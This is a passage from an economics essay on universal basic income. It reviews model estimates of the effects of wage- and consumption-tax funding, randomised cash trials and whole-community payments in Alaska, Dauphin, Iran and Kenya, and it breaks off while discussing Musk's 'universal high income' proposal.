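A reform that doubles taxes would change people's behaviour over decades. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, try to estimate how, using a model of the American economy. People in the model choose whether to go to college, how much to work and save, how much to spend on their children's skills, and how much money to give their children when they grow up.

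Every adult from 16 to 79 receives $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, or about $1,000 a month in 2020 prices. The payment costs 18% of GDP at the start and comes on top of existing programmes. The government funds it by raising the tax on wages enough to balance its budget in every period.

Daruich and Fernández estimate that the average marginal tax rate on wages would eventually rise from about 32% to 67%. People would work 21% fewer hours, the stock of buildings and machines would be 26% smaller, and output would fall by 19.5%. Because the payment would stay the same while the economy shrank, it would grow to more than a fifth of GDP.

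The welfare measure is the share of their consumption that people would give up to avoid the reform. Adults alive when it begins would give up 5.9% on average, and about 27% of them would favour it. People born once the economy has fully adjusted to it would give up 21.9%.

Some adults gain even though the average is a loss. Daruich and Fernández (2022), an earlier version with nearly the same totals, divides the first generation of adults by cognitive skill. The lowest quarter gain 1.7% and the highest quarter lose 13.2%. College graduates lose 11.9%, and adults with only a high-school education lose 3.1%. The low-paid couple in the earlier example might therefore still gain, but by much less than $22,000 a year would suggest, because they and their employers live in a poorer economy.

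To see where the losses come from, Daruich and Fernández first give the payment to a single generation without taxing anyone to fund it. That generation works almost 10% fewer hours, spends 6.7% more on its children's skills and is much better off. When it has to fund its own payment through higher taxes, it loses 4%. Cash experiments can therefore mislead, because their recipients do not fund the payments.

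If everyone receives the payment permanently, people save less, partly because the payment protects them against bad luck and partly because higher taxes leave them less to save. Firms then have fewer machines, wages fall, and the government collects less from taxing capital, so it has to raise the tax on wages again. High taxes also reduce the reward for skill, so parents spend about 11% less on their children's skills, and the next generation earns less and pays less tax.

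Daruich and Fernández test how much children's skills and capital each contribute to the losses by holding them fixed in their model. With children's skills fixed, the loss to later generations falls from 22.3% to 12.6%. With the capital stock and interest rate fixed instead, it falls to 4.2%, and adults at the start gain 2.4%. With all three fixed, later generations lose 0.8% and adults at the start gain 2.7%. Almost all the long-run loss therefore depends on how strongly saving and child-rearing respond to higher taxes, and researchers have little direct evidence about either response over several decades.

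The results also depend on how readily people cut their hours. When Daruich and Fernández reduce that response by a third, today's adults lose 2.1% and later generations 11.7%. These losses are still large, but 22% is not a precise forecast.

### Why a consumption tax looks better

Funding the same payment with a consumption tax turns the losses into gains. Today's adults gain 1.6% on average, later generations gain 7.2%, and 60% of adults would support the reform. However, the tax has to rise by 36 percentage points immediately and 38 eventually, and output still ends up 7% lower.

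Most of the gains from a basic income funded by a consumption tax come from the tax. Daruich and Fernández also simulated a 38-point rise in the consumption tax with no basic income, using the revenue to cut taxes on wages. Today's adults then gained 2.8% and later generations 14.4%, about twice as much as with the basic income. A consumption tax falls partly on existing savings, which people can't avoid by working less, and it doesn't reduce the return on new savings. Retired people living on their savings bear more of it than they would of a tax on wages.

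Daruich and Fernández report that Juan Carlos Conesa, Bo Li and Qian Li also found long-run welfare gains from a payment of similar size, funded by a progressive consumption tax. Conesa, Li and Li's model has no education, and parents in it do not care about their children, so it leaves out one of the two main sources of harm in Daruich and Fernández's model.

*The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2024) compares two sizes of payment that replace the American income-support system and rely on consumption tax. A payment that costs no more than the programmes it replaces raises output and employment and reduces inequality, but it would be too small to live on. A payment of $1,000 a month needs a large tax rise and lowers both output and employment.

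In Daruich and Fernández's model, closing existing programmes helps less than switching taxes. If the basic income replaces the flat transfer of about $1,600 a year that represents some of today's benefits, adults still lose 3% and later generations 12.3%. Savings on administration would not offset the losses from the wage-funded scheme either. Later generations would break even only if those savings came to close to half the cost of all public employees in the country.

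Nezih Guner, Remzi Kaygusuz and Gustavo Ventura find no gain from a basic income and a gain of only 0.06% from replacing means-tested benefits with a negative income tax. In an article by Blei, Ventura says recent macroeconomic research, including Daruich and Fernández's, shows that a basic income is "generically a bad idea". That is a fair description of a large payment funded by taxing wages, but it is too strong for one funded by consumption taxes, on which the models disagree.

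### Adding automation to the models

Daruich and Fernández represent automation as a higher risk of losing work. In their main model, 0.5% of workers aged 16 to 40 are forced out of work over the next 24 years. They raise this share to 5%, 10% and 15%, with a greater risk for people without a degree, and compare each riskier economy with and without a basic income.

| Share of jobs destroyed | Rise in tax rate on wages, percentage points | Welfare of adults at the start | Welfare of later generations |
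|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.5 | −5.9% | −21.9% |
| 5% | 36.1 | −5.9% | −23.6% |
| 10% | 38.4 | −5.7% | −26.4% |
| 15% | 41.3 | −5.7% | −30.7% |

When more people need a basic income, adults at the start benefit slightly more from its protection, since they have already chosen their education and cannot prepare for the new risk. But later generations lose more, because fewer workers fund everyone's payment and each pays a higher tax rate.

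*Well-designed UBI can make automation welfare-improving for all US workers*, an analysis reprinted by Basic Income Today, reaches a far more hopeful conclusion, that workers of every skill level and age can gain from automation combined with a basic income. Borrowing and a progressive income tax would fund the payment, which would cost 5.1% of GDP at its peak. Much of the disagreement with Daruich and Fernández comes from what each study compares. This analysis compares automation plus a basic income with no automation, so the growth from automation helps to compensate the workers who lose out. Daruich and Fernández take automation as given and ask whether a basic income then makes people better off. Their basic income also costs more than three times as much relative to GDP.

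Daruich and Fernández's comparison is more relevant to a worker who cannot stop automation. The more hopeful result still matters to a government deciding whether to encourage automation, because it suggests the gains could be large enough to compensate those who lose.

*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models the policy that workers themselves would vote for. In the model, automation always lowers labour's share of income, and in the long run workers choose to tax capital more heavily than wages to fund a partial basic income. During the transition, however, they do best with lower capital taxes and smaller transfers, presumably because higher taxes would slow the investment that raises their wages. Even the best policy makes workers only 0.7% better off.

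### What happens when output no longer needs workers

Daruich and Fernández's model assumes that the economy always needs people. Its production formula is

output = A × K^(1/3) × H^(2/3)

K is the stock of machines and buildings, H is human work adjusted for skill, and A is overall productivity. If H fell to zero, output would be zero no matter how many machines there were. Labour also receives two thirds of output at every level of automation. When 15% of jobs disappear, the remaining workers become scarcer and their wages rise by about 3% to 4%.

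Daruich and Fernández acknowledge that they did not design the model to explain automation. They raise productivity by hand to offset the output lost with the jobs, and they leave an unemployed person's chance of finding a job unchanged. Their 15% case is therefore still an economy based on work, with more unemployment, and is weak evidence about a society in which software does most of what people now do for pay.

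Under full automation, production could continue without human work, so a basic income would no longer reduce output by leading people to work less or parents to spend less on their children's skills. Children whose parents spent less on their skills might still have poorer lives.

The effect on saving would remain and would matter more. If machines are the scarce resource, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a tax that discouraged people from building them could reduce the output that funds everyone's payment.

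The tax on wages would also raise too little once automation had cut labour's share of output. A 67% tax on all pay raises about 45% of output when labour receives two thirds of it, but about 7% when labour receives a tenth, well short of the 18% that the payment would cost.

Under the 25% income tax, the high earner in the American example pays $50,000 a year, enough for three people's payments. If software took over their job and they had no other income, they would pay nothing. Under the consumption tax, they would still pay tax on what they spent from their savings, until the savings ran out.

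Closing existing benefits could fund a basic income without new revenue only if the taxes behind those benefits kept coming in. Social Security relies mainly on payroll taxes, so much of its funding would disappear as automation reduced wages.

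## Experiments that gave cash to selected people

Daruich and Fernández used a model to predict that one generation would work almost 10% fewer hours if it received about $1,000 a month and paid no extra tax for it. Researchers have tried similar payments on real people since 1968. They usually choose the recipients by lottery and compare them with people who lost the draw. Because only chance decides who gets the money, the payments probably caused any large difference that later appears between the groups.

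| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax trials, 1968 to 1982 | Low-income families at four sets of sites | Up to 50% to 135% of the poverty line, less 30% to 70% of earnings in most versions | 3 years for most | Families with no payment |
| Finland, 2017 to 2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years | Other unemployed people on ordinary benefits |
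| OpenResearch, 2020 to 2023 | 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 people on $50 a month |
| Germany, 2021 to 2024 | 122 workers aged 21 to 40 | €1,200 a month | 3 years | 1,580 people with no payment |
| Alameda, California, 2023 to 2025 | 150 residents | $1,000 a month | 2 years | 180 residents |

### Payments that shrink, and payments that don't

A negative income tax can reduce work in two ways. The money lets people afford to work less, and because the payment shrinks as they earn more, they gain less from extra work. In the other trials in the table, recipients kept the whole payment whatever they earned, so only the first effect applies.

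The American negative income tax trials enrolled about 8,700 participants, including the comparison groups. The economist Gary Burtless found that the payments reduced work effort by about 7% among men and 17% among women. School attendance rose, but researchers saw no noticeable improvement in health. The analyst Jodie Allen warned that lost earnings might offset 50% to 60% of the money paid to two-parent families.

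A small drop in work can do that much damage because the payment to a working family is small. Suppose the maximum payment is $10,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A family that earns $16,000 receives $2,000. If it cuts its earnings by 10%, it loses $1,600 in pay and its payment rises to $2,800. The government then spends $2,800 to make the family $1,200 better off than it would be without the program.

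In Finland, the benefits agency Kela replaced recipients' basic unemployment benefit with a payment of about the same size and let them keep it if they found a job. In the first year they worked no more than the comparison group. Between November 2017 and October 2018 they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. But the government had tightened the conditions for ordinary unemployment benefit in January 2018, and Kela could not separate the two effects. Recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 and the comparison group at 6.8, although fewer than a third of recipients and about a fifth of the comparison group answered that survey.

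The better reward for working therefore made little difference to people who started out unemployed. Poor health, outdated skills or a lack of suitable vacancies probably kept many of them out of work, and a basic income removes none of these.

### $1,000 a month against $50

The research organisation OpenResearch ran the most informative trial, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports its effects on work. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900 a year, which the payment raised by about 40%.

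The recruitment letters offered "$50 or more" a month. All 3,000 people received $50 for a while before the researchers drew the 1,000 who would get the larger sum, so those most likely to lose interest could leave before the draw. The response rate was still 96% after two and a half years. The researchers also used the pay records that employers send to state unemployment insurance offices, for participants who agreed.

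Recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group in the surveys, but 6.6 points less likely in the employers' records. Vivalt and colleagues prefer the combined estimate, a fall of 4.1 points. Employers' records miss some freelance and gig work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year (5.4%) lower than it would have been, and their households' income was about $3,200 lower. Recipients were paid $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so each extra dollar reduced a household's other income by 28 cents and left it 72 cents better off.

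Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. From phone diaries covering whole days, Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement. An earlier account, Truthout's *Largest study on guaranteed basic income proves transformative for participants*, emphasises that much of the drop in hours came from people under 30, who were more likely to be seeking education or training. The revised analysis finds no significant rise in degree completion, though the estimates are larger for younger participants.

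Supporters of a basic income often argue that it lets people hold out for a better job. Recipients' spells out of work lasted 0.8 months longer on average than the comparison group's 7.8 months. They were more likely to have applied for a job recently but applied for fewer positions. They did not end up in better jobs, and the data rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Rossbach and Widerquist expect employers to raise pay once staff can afford to leave, but a trial like this cannot test that, because 1,000 recipients spread over 19 counties are too few for employers to notice.

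Recipients saved little. They spent nearly all of each payment on consumption, mostly everyday goods and services, or used it to make up for working less. They became more interested in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to start one. Their well-being improved in the first year and then fell back to the comparison group's level. A companion paper by Sarah Miller and others, quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, found no improvement in physical health, and its estimates are precise enough to make a sizeable gain unlikely.

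Most of the effects on work grew during the trial and shrank towards the end, when recipients began to look harder for jobs. After the payments stopped, the remaining gap in employment was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the payments did no lasting harm to recipients' job prospects.

Luke Shaefer, a University of Michigan professor who co-directs a cash programme in Flint, told Truthout that it is hard to see these employment effects as "anything but modest". Their effect on the government's budget is modest. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients gained about a dollar of benefit for each dollar the programme cost, because the tax lost on low earnings is small.

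The trial also gives a way to adjust Rossbach and Widerquist's net cost estimate of 2.67% of GDP, which assumes that nobody works less. If households below the break-even income cut their other income by 6.7%, roughly as much as the OpenResearch households did, they would pay about $69 billion less in surtax and the net cost would rise by 9%. The true rise would probably be larger, because the OpenResearch trial did not tax recipients at 50% to fund the payment. If income fell by 17%, the drop in work that Burtless found among women under the negative income tax, the net cost would rise by about 22%.

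### The German workers who kept their jobs

In Germany, recipients did not reduce their work. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* describes the trial, which the economic research institute ran with the campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen using donations from about 140,000 private donors. Participants had jobs and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, so the monthly payment of €1,200 raised their net income by between 46% and 109%. The Brussels Times' *Those receiving basic income do not work less* reports that recipients neither quit nor cut their hours, and that both they and the comparison group averaged about 40 hours a week. According to Frankfurt School, a business school that took part in the study, recipients also became more satisfied at work and mentally healthier.

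The trial was too small to contradict the American one. Jürgen Schupp, its scientific lead, says in UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth* that the researchers drew 107 recipients at random and compared them with 1,580 others. If about 90% of each group had jobs, chance alone could shift the measured gap by about six points in either direction, so a real four-point fall in employment could easily go unnoticed. All the participants were also drawn from more than two million people who had applied for a basic income, and some of them may have wanted to prove that it works.

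It is still useful evidence against people with steady jobs leaving them in large numbers, because a fall of 20 points would have been obvious.

### Three people in the Bay Area

A recent American report gives much more detail about individual recipients but far fewer measurements. In October 2026 the New York Times described pilot programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year, with funding from Google. California Sun's *Universal income eases burdens in Santa Cruz* (2026) says the reporter followed three participants who had all been homeless. One of them, Mikole Weeks, paid for swimming lessons for her toddler and enrolled in community college. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), an interview with the reporter, adds that her mother and sister moved in within three months, so the payment was soon helping four people.

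These stories show how much a little security matters to someone with almost nothing, and the reporter points out that economic data don't measure much of that value. The stories can't establish what the money caused, because nobody knows what these three people would have done without it.

Google's philanthropic arm has also paid for randomised trials of cash payments to homeless people in the area, according to J-PAL North America's *BAE Incubator partner series, part five*. One, described by Local Housing Solutions, was designed to enrol 450 families leaving homelessness and give each either $1,000 or $50 a month for a year.

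### Thirty American pilots

American cities and charities have run so many of these programmes that either side of the argument can find a few results to support it. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, tried to count them all in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. They found 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid a total of $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 52 had published results for individuals. Of those, 35 had chosen recipients at random, and 30 of the 35 reported an effect on employment.

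Across the 30 pilots, recipients were on average 0.8 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have a job when the payments ended. The results ranged from 18.9 points less likely to 20 points more likely, and the median was half a point less likely. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, which had 55% of all recipients, the average effect was a fall of 3.2 points.

| Pilot | Recipients | Monthly payment | Effect on share employed, percentage points |
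|---|---|---|---|
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 | −4.0 |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $400 | +0.2 |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $1,000 | −4.1 |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | About $450 | −5.0 |
| The other 26, on average | 100 to 402 each | Mostly $500 or so | +1.4 |

Both averages are correct calculations from the individual results that Corinth and Mayhew list. But the +0.8 average gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. Weighting each pilot by its number of recipients changes the average to a fall of about 0.4 points.

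The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that funded some of the early pilots, reads the evidence differently. In *What happens to work when people receive a guaranteed income?* (2026), it reviews more than 40 programmes and concludes that cash strengthens employment. In one of its examples, a twelve-month pilot, the share of participants working full time rose by 10 percentage points. The review mixes randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. A rise among participants is hard to interpret by itself because many pilots began in 2021 and 2022, when employers were hiring again after the pandemic and people without the payment were also finding jobs.

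### Why the small pilots look better

Part of the reason is chance. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. In groups of that size, with about half of the people in work, chance can move the measured effect by about 11 points either way. If the true effect everywhere were a fall of four points, some small pilots would still show a gain of five and others a loss of 13. Results from small pilots do vary in this way. In Corinth and Mayhew's list, the Alameda trial shows a fall of seven points, and a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 130 recipients, shows a gain of 17.

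Chance should push some results up and others down, though, so it doesn't easily explain why the 26 small pilots average above zero. Their average of +1.4 has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the large pilots' −3.2 falls slightly outside that range. Something else may be raising the small pilots' results.

Dropout is the most likely explanation. In the 26 pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it, an average of 37% of participants had dropped out by the end. Suppose a pilot has 100 recipients and 100 people in its comparison group, and 50 in each have a job, so the cash has no effect on employment. All the recipients answer the last survey because they are grateful or still receiving money. In the comparison group, 20 of the people with jobs are too busy to reply and ten of the others can't be reached. That leaves 30 workers among 70 respondents, or 43%, compared with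 50% of recipients, so the cash appears to have raised employment by seven percentage points.

Dropout could also bias a result downwards, and nobody can tell the direction of the bias in a particular pilot without knowing what happened to the people who dropped out. BIG:LEAP, one of the big pilots, lost 55% of its original sample, so its size is less reassuring than it looks. OpenResearch stands out for keeping nearly everyone.

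Almost all the pilots also rely on what people say about their own work. In the OpenResearch trial, the fall in employment measured by surveys alone was about a third of that in employers' records. If recipients elsewhere also overstate their work a little, perhaps because they know that critics expect them to stop working, survey-only pilots will understate any fall in employment. Baltimore's pilot also counted unpaid care at home as employment, and Corinth and Mayhew could not separate it out.

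Of the 122 pilots, 70 have published no report. Some are still running, but an organisation that set out to show that cash works may be slow to publish a disappointing result.

The American evidence therefore suggests that employment falls by perhaps three or four percentage points among low-income adults who receive several hundred to a thousand dollars a month. Corinth and Mayhew convert the result of the large pilots into an income elasticity of −0.18, which means that a 10% rise in income reduces a person's likelihood of working by about 1.8%. Studies of other kinds of extra income mostly find elasticities between zero and −0.12, so the effect in the large pilots is slightly larger than usual.

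Employment is only one reason to give people money. In a review of careful evaluations, University of Chicago Urban Labs finds that larger payments seem to help people move and pay for their own housing, while the evidence on their finances is mixed. Peng, Noonan and Woronkowicz (2024) cite a separate review of earlier trials in rich countries, which found little evidence that a guaranteed income reduces poverty more than the conditional help already available. That comparison is more relevant to countries with generous benefits than to a childless American who would otherwise get almost nothing.

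### What the trials leave out

None of these trials taxed its recipients to pay for the scheme, and in Daruich and Fernández's model that tax causes most of the harm. The payments were also temporary. The OpenResearch recipients got $36,000 each over three years, while a permanent payment of $12,000 a year would add up to $480,000 over a 40-year working life. Somebody with 40 years of payments ahead can afford to work much less than somebody with three. American lottery winners, whose money can last for life, cut their earnings by about 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, according to a study that Corinth and Mayhew cite. The OpenResearch participants cut theirs by 16 cents.

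The gap may exaggerate the importance of permanence. Lottery players tend to be richer than the people in cash trials, and the OpenResearch recipients spent nearly all the money as it came in rather than spreading it over a lifetime. The negative income tax trials could even have overstated how much a permanent program would reduce work. Because payments fell as earnings rose, families lost less income by taking time off, but only for three years, so a family that wanted a break had a reason to take it then.

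Another gap is that none of these trials included many accountants or programmers, whom software may displace first. In the average American pilot, 71% of recipients were women, 74% had children and only about half had a job at the start. The German trial excluded anybody who took home more than €2,600 a month. Vivalt and colleagues found that households with higher incomes at the start cut their earnings more, so the average effect may not apply to the middle class.

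A trial with a thousand scattered recipients cannot change prices, wages or what neighbours think of people who don't work. Payments in Alaska, Iran, Kenya and the Canadian town of Dauphin reached whole communities, so they are better evidence on those effects.

The most serious gap in this evidence for an automated society is that nearly everyone in the trials lived among employers who wanted workers. The trials therefore measure whether cash draws people out of jobs that exist. The Germans whose mental health improved were still working, so their results don't show what €1,200 a month would do for someone whose job had gone. The Finnish trial comes closest, since all its participants were unemployed when it started, but they too lived in a country where most adults worked, and their payments lasted only two years rather than the rest of their lives.

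The OpenResearch diaries offer a little evidence on what people do with freed time. People spent most of it on leisure, and the gain in well-being had disappeared after a year. But they chose to give up an hour or two of work a week, so we can't infer how a person would cope with losing all 40 hours because no employer needs them.

These estimates would no longer apply if wages fell far enough. The elasticity of −0.18 comes from payments that raised household income by about 40% on average. For the worker in the earlier example who earns $4,000 a year competing with a cheap machine, the floor payment would be four times the wage. Almost anyone might stop working at that point, and no trial has tested that situation.

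### When less work costs less

A fall in work effort costs the rest of society something today because people lose the goods and services that the missing hours would have produced, and the government loses the tax on them. For a small change, the loss of output is roughly

percentage fall in output ≈ labour share × percentage fall in work

Suppose a basic income led everybody to work 6% less, a slightly larger reduction than among the OpenResearch recipients. If workers earn about what their work adds to production, and labour receives about half of national income, output would fall by 3%, or nearly $1 trillion a year in the American economy of 2026. If the government collects 25% of labour income in tax, it would lose about $240 billion a year in revenue and have to raise taxes on everyone still earning to make that up.

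If automation had reduced labour's share of income to a tenth, the same 6% fall in work would reduce output by 0.6% and revenue by about $48 billion. Under full automation it would reduce neither, and the main remaining economic objection would be the effect of taxes on saving.

Even before that point, people quitting work may do little harm if there are many more applicants than jobs. When a cashier quits and 50 people want the job, the shop fills it within a week. The cash has then changed who works but not how much is produced, and the job may have gone to someone who wants it more. This argument fails for jobs that few people can do.

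It also fails if automation stops short of some essential task. In the court-case example, only people can appear before a judge. If these advocates worked 6% fewer hours because of a basic income, the courts would hear 6% fewer cases, however much software the country had.

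## Payments to whole communities, and their effect on jobs and prices

When a whole town receives cash, instead of a few scattered people, shops sell more and may need extra staff. Sellers may raise their prices, and employers may have to pay more to keep workers who want shorter hours. People may also find it easier to stop working if their friends have stopped too.

Payments to a whole community can raise employment as well as lower it. Calnitsky and Latner (2017), in *Basic Income in a Small Town*, imagine an economy of three people, two of whom work 40 hours a week while the third has no job. If a basic income leads both workers to cut back to 30 hours, the 20 hours they give up could become a job for the third person.

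Extra spending can create jobs too. If money comes from outside a town, and people spend a share m of every dollar on things produced locally, each dollar paid out eventually adds

m ÷ (1 − m)

dollars to local income. With m at one half, local businesses and their staff earn 50 cents from the first round of spending, 25 cents from the next, and so on, up to a total of one dollar. This works only if the town has idle workers or half-empty shops, because otherwise the spending pushes up prices instead of output. A tax on the town's own residents would also remove much of the spending that the payment added.

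| Place | Recipients | Payment | Size relative to local income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents | About $1,500 a year each, in 2010 dollars | About 7% of labour income |
| Dauphin, Canada, 1970s | Any family with a low enough income | Up to 19,500 Canadian dollars a year for a family of four, in 2014 dollars | 38% of the median family income |
| Iran, since 2010 | All citizens | About $40 a month each at first | 26% to 29% of median income in 2011 |
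| Western Kenya, 2014 to 2017 | The poorest third of households in chosen villages | About $1,000 once | 17% of local GDP in the peak year |
| Kenya, since 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day for 12 years | About 15% of village spending |

### Whether people stopped working

Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a state investment fund that it built from oil revenue. Because the whole state receives the money, Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared it with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They chose the weights so that the average matched Alaska's employment, industries and population in the five years before the dividend began.

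From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans with a job was on average 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic version, which is practically no difference. The share who worked part-time was 1.8 points higher, a rise of 17%, and the increase was largest among married women. Some of the new part-time workers probably moved from full-time jobs, but others may have had no job before.

The dividend might have been expected to reduce employment. The average household's payments over a lifetime are worth about $119,000 today, and by the results of a study of lottery winners, a sum that size would lower employment by 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that local spending made up for much of this. They assume that Alaskans spend half the dividend, that 69% of that spending stays in the state, and that every $100,000 spent creates 1.9 jobs. For an average dividend of $1,495 per resident,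 the extra jobs per resident come to

0.69 × 0.5 × 1.9 × ($1,495 ÷ $100,000) ≈ 0.010

or one point of employment. The two effects together would lower employment by 0.7 points.

The data cannot confirm that explanation. The margin of error on the employment result runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so the data are also consistent with a fall of 1.7 points that extra spending did nothing to offset. Jones and Marinescu found that jobs fell in industries that sell outside Alaska and held steady in those that depend on local customers, as their explanation implies, but no combination of other states matched Alaska's industries well. The evidence does rule out a mass exit from work. It is weaker evidence about a floor payment, which would be several times larger. Alaska also introduced no new tax to fund the dividend, and had just repealed its income tax.

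The result from Dauphin, a town of just under 9,000 people in Manitoba, Canada, was much less reassuring. In the mid-1970s an experiment called Mincome offered every family there a guaranteed income, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Roughly a fifth of the residents took payments at some point. The project ran short of money and closed without a final report, and most of the Dauphin data went unused for decades.

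Calnitsky and Latner compared 147 Dauphin households with 100 households elsewhere in Manitoba that received nothing. They also looked at 45 households that had the same offer but whose neighbours did not.

| Share of households earning a wage | Before | During | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 |
| Scattered recipients | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 |
| Dauphin recipients | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 |

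The fall in Dauphin was 11.3 points larger than among households without payments and 3.1 points larger than among the scattered recipients. Calnitsky and Latner attribute the 3.1-point difference to living in a community where everyone had the option. One young married man told the experimenters that he had joined because "everybody else was".

Both estimates are uncertain. With only 45 scattered households in the sample, the true community effect could easily be zero. The 11.3 points may be too high, because 39% of the Dauphin sample was over 50, against 13% of the households without payments, and some of these older people would have retired anyway. It may also be too high because households that expected to lose a wage had the most reason to sign up. In Winnipeg, where the same experiment chose recipients at random, men cut their hours by about 1% and women by 3% to 4%.

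In Dauphin, the guarantee seems to have made workers scarcer and pushed up wages. BIEN summarises a later article in which Calnitsky found support for this view in an old survey of local firms. Rossbach and Widerquist expect the same effect on pay.

Iran's payments were far larger relative to income than Alaska's, and they reached more than 70 million people. The government started them in December 2010 to compensate for a sudden rise in bread and energy prices of between two and nine times. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei studied the payments' effect on work in *Cash transfers and labor supply* (2018), and they explain their method in an article for the International Growth Centre, *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* (2018). They compared the roughly 30% of households that missed the registration deadline, and so got their first money three months late, with households that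 the government paid on time. They also compared families for whom the payment was a large share of income (44% in the poorest fifth) with families for whom it was a small share (3% in the richest fifth).

Neither comparison showed a general fall in work, and women and the self-employed worked somewhat more. In their working paper, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei report one exception, young people with weak ties to the labour market. Three months gave households little time to change their working lives, though, and those paid later knew the money was coming. Both comparisons also included only Iranians who received payments, so they would miss any effect on work that was the same for everyone.

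The Kenyan scheme offers better evidence on long-lasting payments, which the American trials lacked. The charity GiveDirectly promised the adults in 44 villages 12 years of payments. Researchers chose the villages by lottery and left 100 others without payments, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* that, about two years in, adults in the paid villages worked as many hours in total as people in the comparison villages. They did less paid work on farms and spent more time running their own small businesses. The number of businesses outside farming rose by 25%, and wages went up.

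The economies of villages that received the same monthly amount for only two years expanded less, even though those villages had received about as much cash by then. Promising payments for longer therefore seems to encourage people to invest, at least where many of them cannot borrow. The result may not carry over to a rich country, where an unemployed accountant, for example, would probably have less use for a market stall and some stock.

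### Hospital visits in Dauphin

Supporters of a basic income sometimes argue that better health would repay part of its cost, and Dauphin has been their main evidence. In *The Town with No Poverty*, Forget (2011) matched each resident with three similar people elsewhere in Manitoba. Before the experiment, hospital stays were 8.5% more common in Dauphin than in the comparison group. By its end the gap had closed, which Forget attributed to the guaranteed income. Only about a third of families qualified for payments at any time, so Forget suggested that the guarantee also reassured people who never drew on it.

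Green (2021), in *A Reanalysis of 'The Town with No Poverty'*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Green, who also co-wrote the British Columbia panel's report, notes that the gap was already narrowing before the payments began and kept narrowing for seven years after they ended. After allowing for this trend, Green estimates that hospital use in Dauphin was about 5% higher during the experiment than it would otherwise have been.

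Green's account is more convincing, because some of the largest falls came after the payments had stopped, when there was no longer a guarantee to reassure anybody. His account does not imply that the money made people ill, since they may have used it to take time off for treatment they had put off. That would be good for them but would not save the health service money. Forget found no effect on birth weight, the clearest measure of health itself in the data.

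### Why prices barely moved in Kenya and doubled in Iran

The one-off payments in western Kenya were a severe test of whether cash raises prices, because they amounted to 17% of local GDP in the peak year, a larger share than the floor payment would take of American GDP. For *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues chose at random which of 653 villages would receive money. Two thirds of the villages received it in some areas and one third in others, so that the researchers could measure effects that spilled over between villages.

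The payments raised prices by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when most of the money was arriving. Households that received nothing were spending 13% more after 18 months, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar paid out raised local income by about $2.50.

Egger and colleagues think local businesses had spare capacity. The typical shop or workshop had one worker, its owner, and the average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for farmers to bring grain can grind more without charging more.

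The result depends on where the money came from. Donors outside the area provided the payments, so no local resident had to spend less to fund them. The payments were less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, and the area could buy extra goods from the rest of the country. A nation that paid everybody could get extra goods from outside only by importing more.

Iran's government paid everybody, and expected to cover the payments by selling energy at higher prices. The payments cost considerably more than those sales earned, and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour (2020), in *Cash Transfers, Food Consumption, and Nutrition of the Poor in Iran*, say that this fuelled inflation. International sanctions and a collapse in the currency pushed prices up further, so the payments explain only part of the rise.

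According to the Economic Research Forum, a research network that covers the Middle East, the share of Iranians living in poverty fell from 22.5% to 10.6% after the payments began. But prices more than doubled over the next five years, while the payment hardly changed in rials. Inflation reduced its value every year, and it fell from 26% of median income in 2011 to 3% in 2019. Salehi-Isfahani concludes in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that such payments must finance themselves rather than depend on the general budget.

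### Musk's claim that output will outrun money

In April 2026 Elon Musk proposed a "universal high income", which the federal government would pay by cheque to deal with unemployment caused by AI. In a post reprinted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), he argued that it would cause no inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply".

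The argument rests on an old identity in economics:

money supply × number of times each dollar changes hands in a year = price level × output

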